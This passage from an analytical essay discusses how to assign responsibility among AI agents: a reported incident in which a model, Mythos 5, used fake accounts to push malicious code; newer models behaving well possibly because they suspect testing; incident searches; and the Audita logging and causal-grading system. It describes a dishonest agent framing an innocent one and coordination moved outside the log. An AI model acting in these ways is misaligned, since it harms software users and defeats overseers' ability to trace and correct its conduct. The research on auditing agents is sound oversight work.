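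One possible standard is the conduct of a comparable machine, which the European Commission's expert group proposed for machines that outperform people. Mythos 5 does badly by that standard, because the newer Opus 5.5 did not continue the attack in any replay. But the comparison is unfair if Opus 5.5 behaved well only because it suspected a test. Järviniemi and colleagues think such suspicion may be part of the explanation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they noticed more often that they were being tested.

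### Can the record be trusted?

All of this assumes that the reviewer has the right records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a separate inquiry into four incidents. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. The fourth came to light while staff were gathering material for outside reviewers. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

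Even a complete record can be hard to interpret. The Who&When benchmark, published in 2025, tests whether a language model can read the log of a failed task and identify which of several AI agents made the decisive error, and at which step. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, report that the best methods originally named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. In their own rerun on the benchmark's 184 logs, one method did best at naming the agent, with 51.1%, and another at naming the step, with 33.7%. They used Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model, so current models may well do better.

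The benchmark accepts only one culprit per failure, a flaw that better models would not fix. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of the logs, an agent with a duty to check or coordinate the work stayed silent through the decisive error but was not labelled the culprit.

Their system, Audita, is designed to produce better evidence and a more detailed verdict. Every agent signs its messages with a cryptographic key, cites the messages it is acting on, and states what effect it intends. A recorder seals the messages into a log at regular intervals, so that anyone can detect a later change. After a harmful outcome, Audita analyses the log in stages:

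1. It discards every command whose intended effect never reached the outcome. This removes cases of preemption, such as the slower assassin's shot.
2. It looks for causes among the remaining commands and omissions, using the modified Halpern-Pearl definition.
3. It reruns the events without each supposed cause and drops the cause if the risk of the outcome does not fall.

Each cause also receives a grade,

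1 / (|X| + |W|),

where |X| is the number of facts that one has to change to avoid the outcome and |W| is the number that one has to hold fixed. An agent's grade is the highest that any of its messages or omissions receives. An agent whose act was a but-for cause gets 1. With the two merged fires, one has to remove both, so each gets 1/2. In Stapleton's bus case, one has to remove eight of the twenty people, so each gets 1/8. The grades need not add up to 1 and do not divide liability.

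The final report has separate parts for duty, breach, causation and harm, so it can record that an agent broke a duty without affecting the outcome, as the hospital did in *Barnett*.

Du and Chen tested Audita on a group of language models that solved school mathematics problems together. The error, measured as the distance from the true distribution of responsibility, was 0.589 for a language model that read the log, 0.223 for the best competing method and 0.159 for the version of Audita that works without the correct answers. On simulated robot accidents based on public accident records, Audita made no errors. It blamed nobody in 300 trials of accidents with no culprit, whereas the language models always named someone, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "none".

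These results show only that Audita calculates its grades correctly. They don't establish that a court or an engineer should accept the grades, because the "true" responsibility comes from the same kind of definition that Audita applies. The tests against tampering are more persuasive. Forged messages in an unsigned log caused an innocent agent to be blamed in all 450 trials, but the verdict did not change when the log was signed.

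Another test supports reporting breach separately from causation. A dishonest agent can adopt a policy of doing harm only if an innocent agent sends some routine message, which makes the message a but-for cause of the harm. Du and Chen simulated 600 such incidents, and the innocent agent counted as a full cause in every one. Audita never classified that agent as culpable, because it had broken no duty.

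Verdicts on culpability depend heavily on the choice of duties. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of conduct and kept the causal facts the same, the verdict changed in 69.8% of cases. They also prove that where honest mistakes are possible, no standard based only on the record can both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every wrong output that caused harm.

Audita does not test whether a choice guaranteed an outcome, so a reviewer who wants a STIT verdict has to add that step. Its own guarantees assume that the system is exactly repeatable, that the agents influence each other only through the recorded channel, and that nobody steals a key. Exact repetition requires fixed weights, seeds and software, and on a commercial service the reruns provide only statistical evidence. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination out of the record, Audita failed to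 detect some responsibility but still assigned none wrongly.

In AISI's case, the recorded channel would have ended at the edge of the test network. Audita could have shown which commands the model sent, but the maintainer and the websites signed nothing, so a reviewer would still have had to ask the maintainer why the code was never merged.
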